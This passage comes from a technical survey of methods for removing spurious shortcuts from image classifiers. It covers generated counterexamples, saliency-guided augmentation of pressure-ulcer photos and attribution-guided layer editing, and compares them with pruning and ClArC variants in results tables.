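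Stronger shrinkage at first narrows the accuracy gap between pictures with and without the artifact. Beyond some point, accuracy falls on both because the method starts removing features the network needs. Using too few vetted pictures can cause the same damage, since a useful feature missing from them looks like an artifact.

Refinement can also make a classifier worse on particular groups. In a test on celebrity photographs, it made a classifier better at finding blond people who wore neckties or had goatees, but worse at finding those in hats or blurry pictures. When the hair is hard to see, the classifier may have only weakly related clues to rely on.

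### Training on altered examples

Adding examples in which the artifact doesn't match the label gives the network a reason to ignore it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, produce such examples automatically:

1. An image generator makes a small change to a training picture that causes the classifier to switch its answer.
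2. A teacher, either a person or a program, judges whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The researchers retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. When the generator edits a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier will call it "not blond", it may turn her into a man and leave the hair blond. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the picture becomes a new training example of a blond man, a group that was rare in the original data.

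The table compares this method with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, a later variant that penalises sensitivity along the artifact's direction. Each score is the average accuracy across four groups (the two classes, with and without the spurious feature), so the feature doesn't help overall. Guessing would score 50%. The test data come from the same source as the training data.

| Task and spurious feature | Original | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterexamples |
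|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; copyright tag in the corner | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles; size | 65.9% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Input pruning couldn't have solved the follicle task, because a follicle's size isn't a region that one can cut out. An attribution map that highlights the follicle also doesn't show whether the network is using the follicle's size or its cells. Bender and colleagues give this kind of limitation as a reason for using generated pictures instead.

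However, the method depends on good judgements. In most experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the spurious link, and a developer with a real artifact problem wouldn't have such data. On the squares task, the only one where the researchers tried a human teacher, the human also improved the classifier, while random judgements reduced its accuracy to chance. The method also depends on the image generator. With three alternative generators, accuracy on the cancer task was no higher than the original classifier's, and with two of them it was lower.

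People can also alter the pictures by hand. In *Improving Clinical Generalization of Pressure Ulcer Stage Classification Through Saliency-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), Choi, Rhee and colleagues trained a network to find pressure ulcers in photographs and grade them from 1 to 4. They then painted white specks and strokes onto 296 pictures to imitate ointment and the edges of dressings, and continued training. They used a saliency map to help avoid covering the parts that seemed to determine the grade.

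On validation data from the original collection, mean average precision, which measures both finding the ulcer and grading it correctly, fell from 0.96 to 0.85. On 38 newly taken hospital photographs, accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.89. These results are consistent with the model relying less on the shortcut, but the rise amounts to only about five photographs. Even if the second model corrected five and made no new errors, all five changes would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. The original pictures also came from a single institution, so this is weak evidence about other hospitals.

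The study also can't show that the saliency map helped, because Choi and colleagues didn't compare their model with one given the same extra training on unpainted pictures, or on pictures painted at random. Their map was the average activation of one layer, which shows where the network is active but not which parts of the picture affect the grade.

### Editing one layer

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use attribution to decide which layer of a trained network to change. They begin with a picture containing an artifact and a cleaned copy of it. At a given layer, the picture with the artifact produces an input k\*, and the cleaned copy shows what the layer's output should be. They then change the layer's weights W to

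W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C summarises the inputs that the layer normally gets, and the vector Λ is chosen to bring the output for k\* as close as possible to the clean one. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k). This is close to zero for inputs that have little in common with k\*, so the edit mostly affects pictures with the artifact.

They choose which layer to edit by calculating integrated gradients along the path from the picture with the artifact to the cleaned copy. Each layer's attributions add up to the same total change in the output, so layers of different sizes can be compared. They weight each layer's attributions by the direction of the possible edit, change the layer with the highest score, and repeat until the two pictures give similar outputs or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

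In one experiment, the researchers added a pattern to some CIFAR-10 training pictures of one class. The table gives accuracy on test pictures from the same source. If a network no longer relies on the pattern, its accuracy on the affected class should be the same with and without the pattern.

| Method | Cleaned examples | All classes | Affected class, no pattern | Affected class, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
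| Original | None | 94.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Continued training | 20 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 99.6% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.4% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Layer editing | 1 | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Layer editing | 20 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

P-ClArC closed the gap by making the network fail on the class altogether. The direction it removed probably contained features of the class as well as the pattern, as would happen in the two-machine laboratory. Layer editing closed the gap with almost no loss. The table leaves out pictures of other classes with the pattern, where a shortcut would cause mistakes. In a related experiment with a planted trigger, though, one cleaned example cut the share of pictures that the trigger sent to the wrong class from 99.9% to 1.3%.

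The original network recognised 87.5% of harmless skin lesions with coloured patches beside them but only 61.5% of those without. After editing with ten cleaned pictures, it recognised 62.5% and 61.0%, respectively. The edit removed most of the benefit from the patches but did not make the network better at recognising the lesions themselves. The remaining gap was 1.5 percentage points when Yang and colleagues chose which layer to edit by attribution, compared with 4.5 when they always edited the last layer.

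### Compared with input pruning

| Method | What one needs | Training | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input pruning | A region to remove from every input | Full retraining | Retrain with the region included |
| Sensitivity penalty | Marked regions on training examples | Full training, with an extra gradient calculation at each step | Retrain without the penalty |
| P-ClArC | Examples with and without the artifact | One linear classifier | Take out the inserted step |
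| A-ClArC | The same examples, or a copy of the artifact to paste in | Continued training | Restore the saved weights |
| Exposure minimisation | Vetted examples; the artifact can be unknown | None | Take out the scaling |
| Generated counterexamples | An image generator and a teacher | Repeated retraining | Restore the saved weights |
| Layer editing | At least one picture with the artifact and a cleaned copy | Brief changes to one layer at a time | Restore the saved weights |

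Input pruning is the simplest choice when an artifact stays in one place, the classifier can do without that region, and retraining is practical. Unlike most of the other methods, it also has no strength setting to tune.

A sensitivity penalty suits artifacts that appear in different places, because the marked region can differ between training pictures and nobody has to mark new pictures when the model is in use. For a large pretrained network, P-ClArC, exposure minimisation and layer editing take much less computation than retraining. P-ClArC and exposure minimisation are also easy to switch off, so a developer can test the same network with and without the correction on data from a new source and keep whichever version does better.
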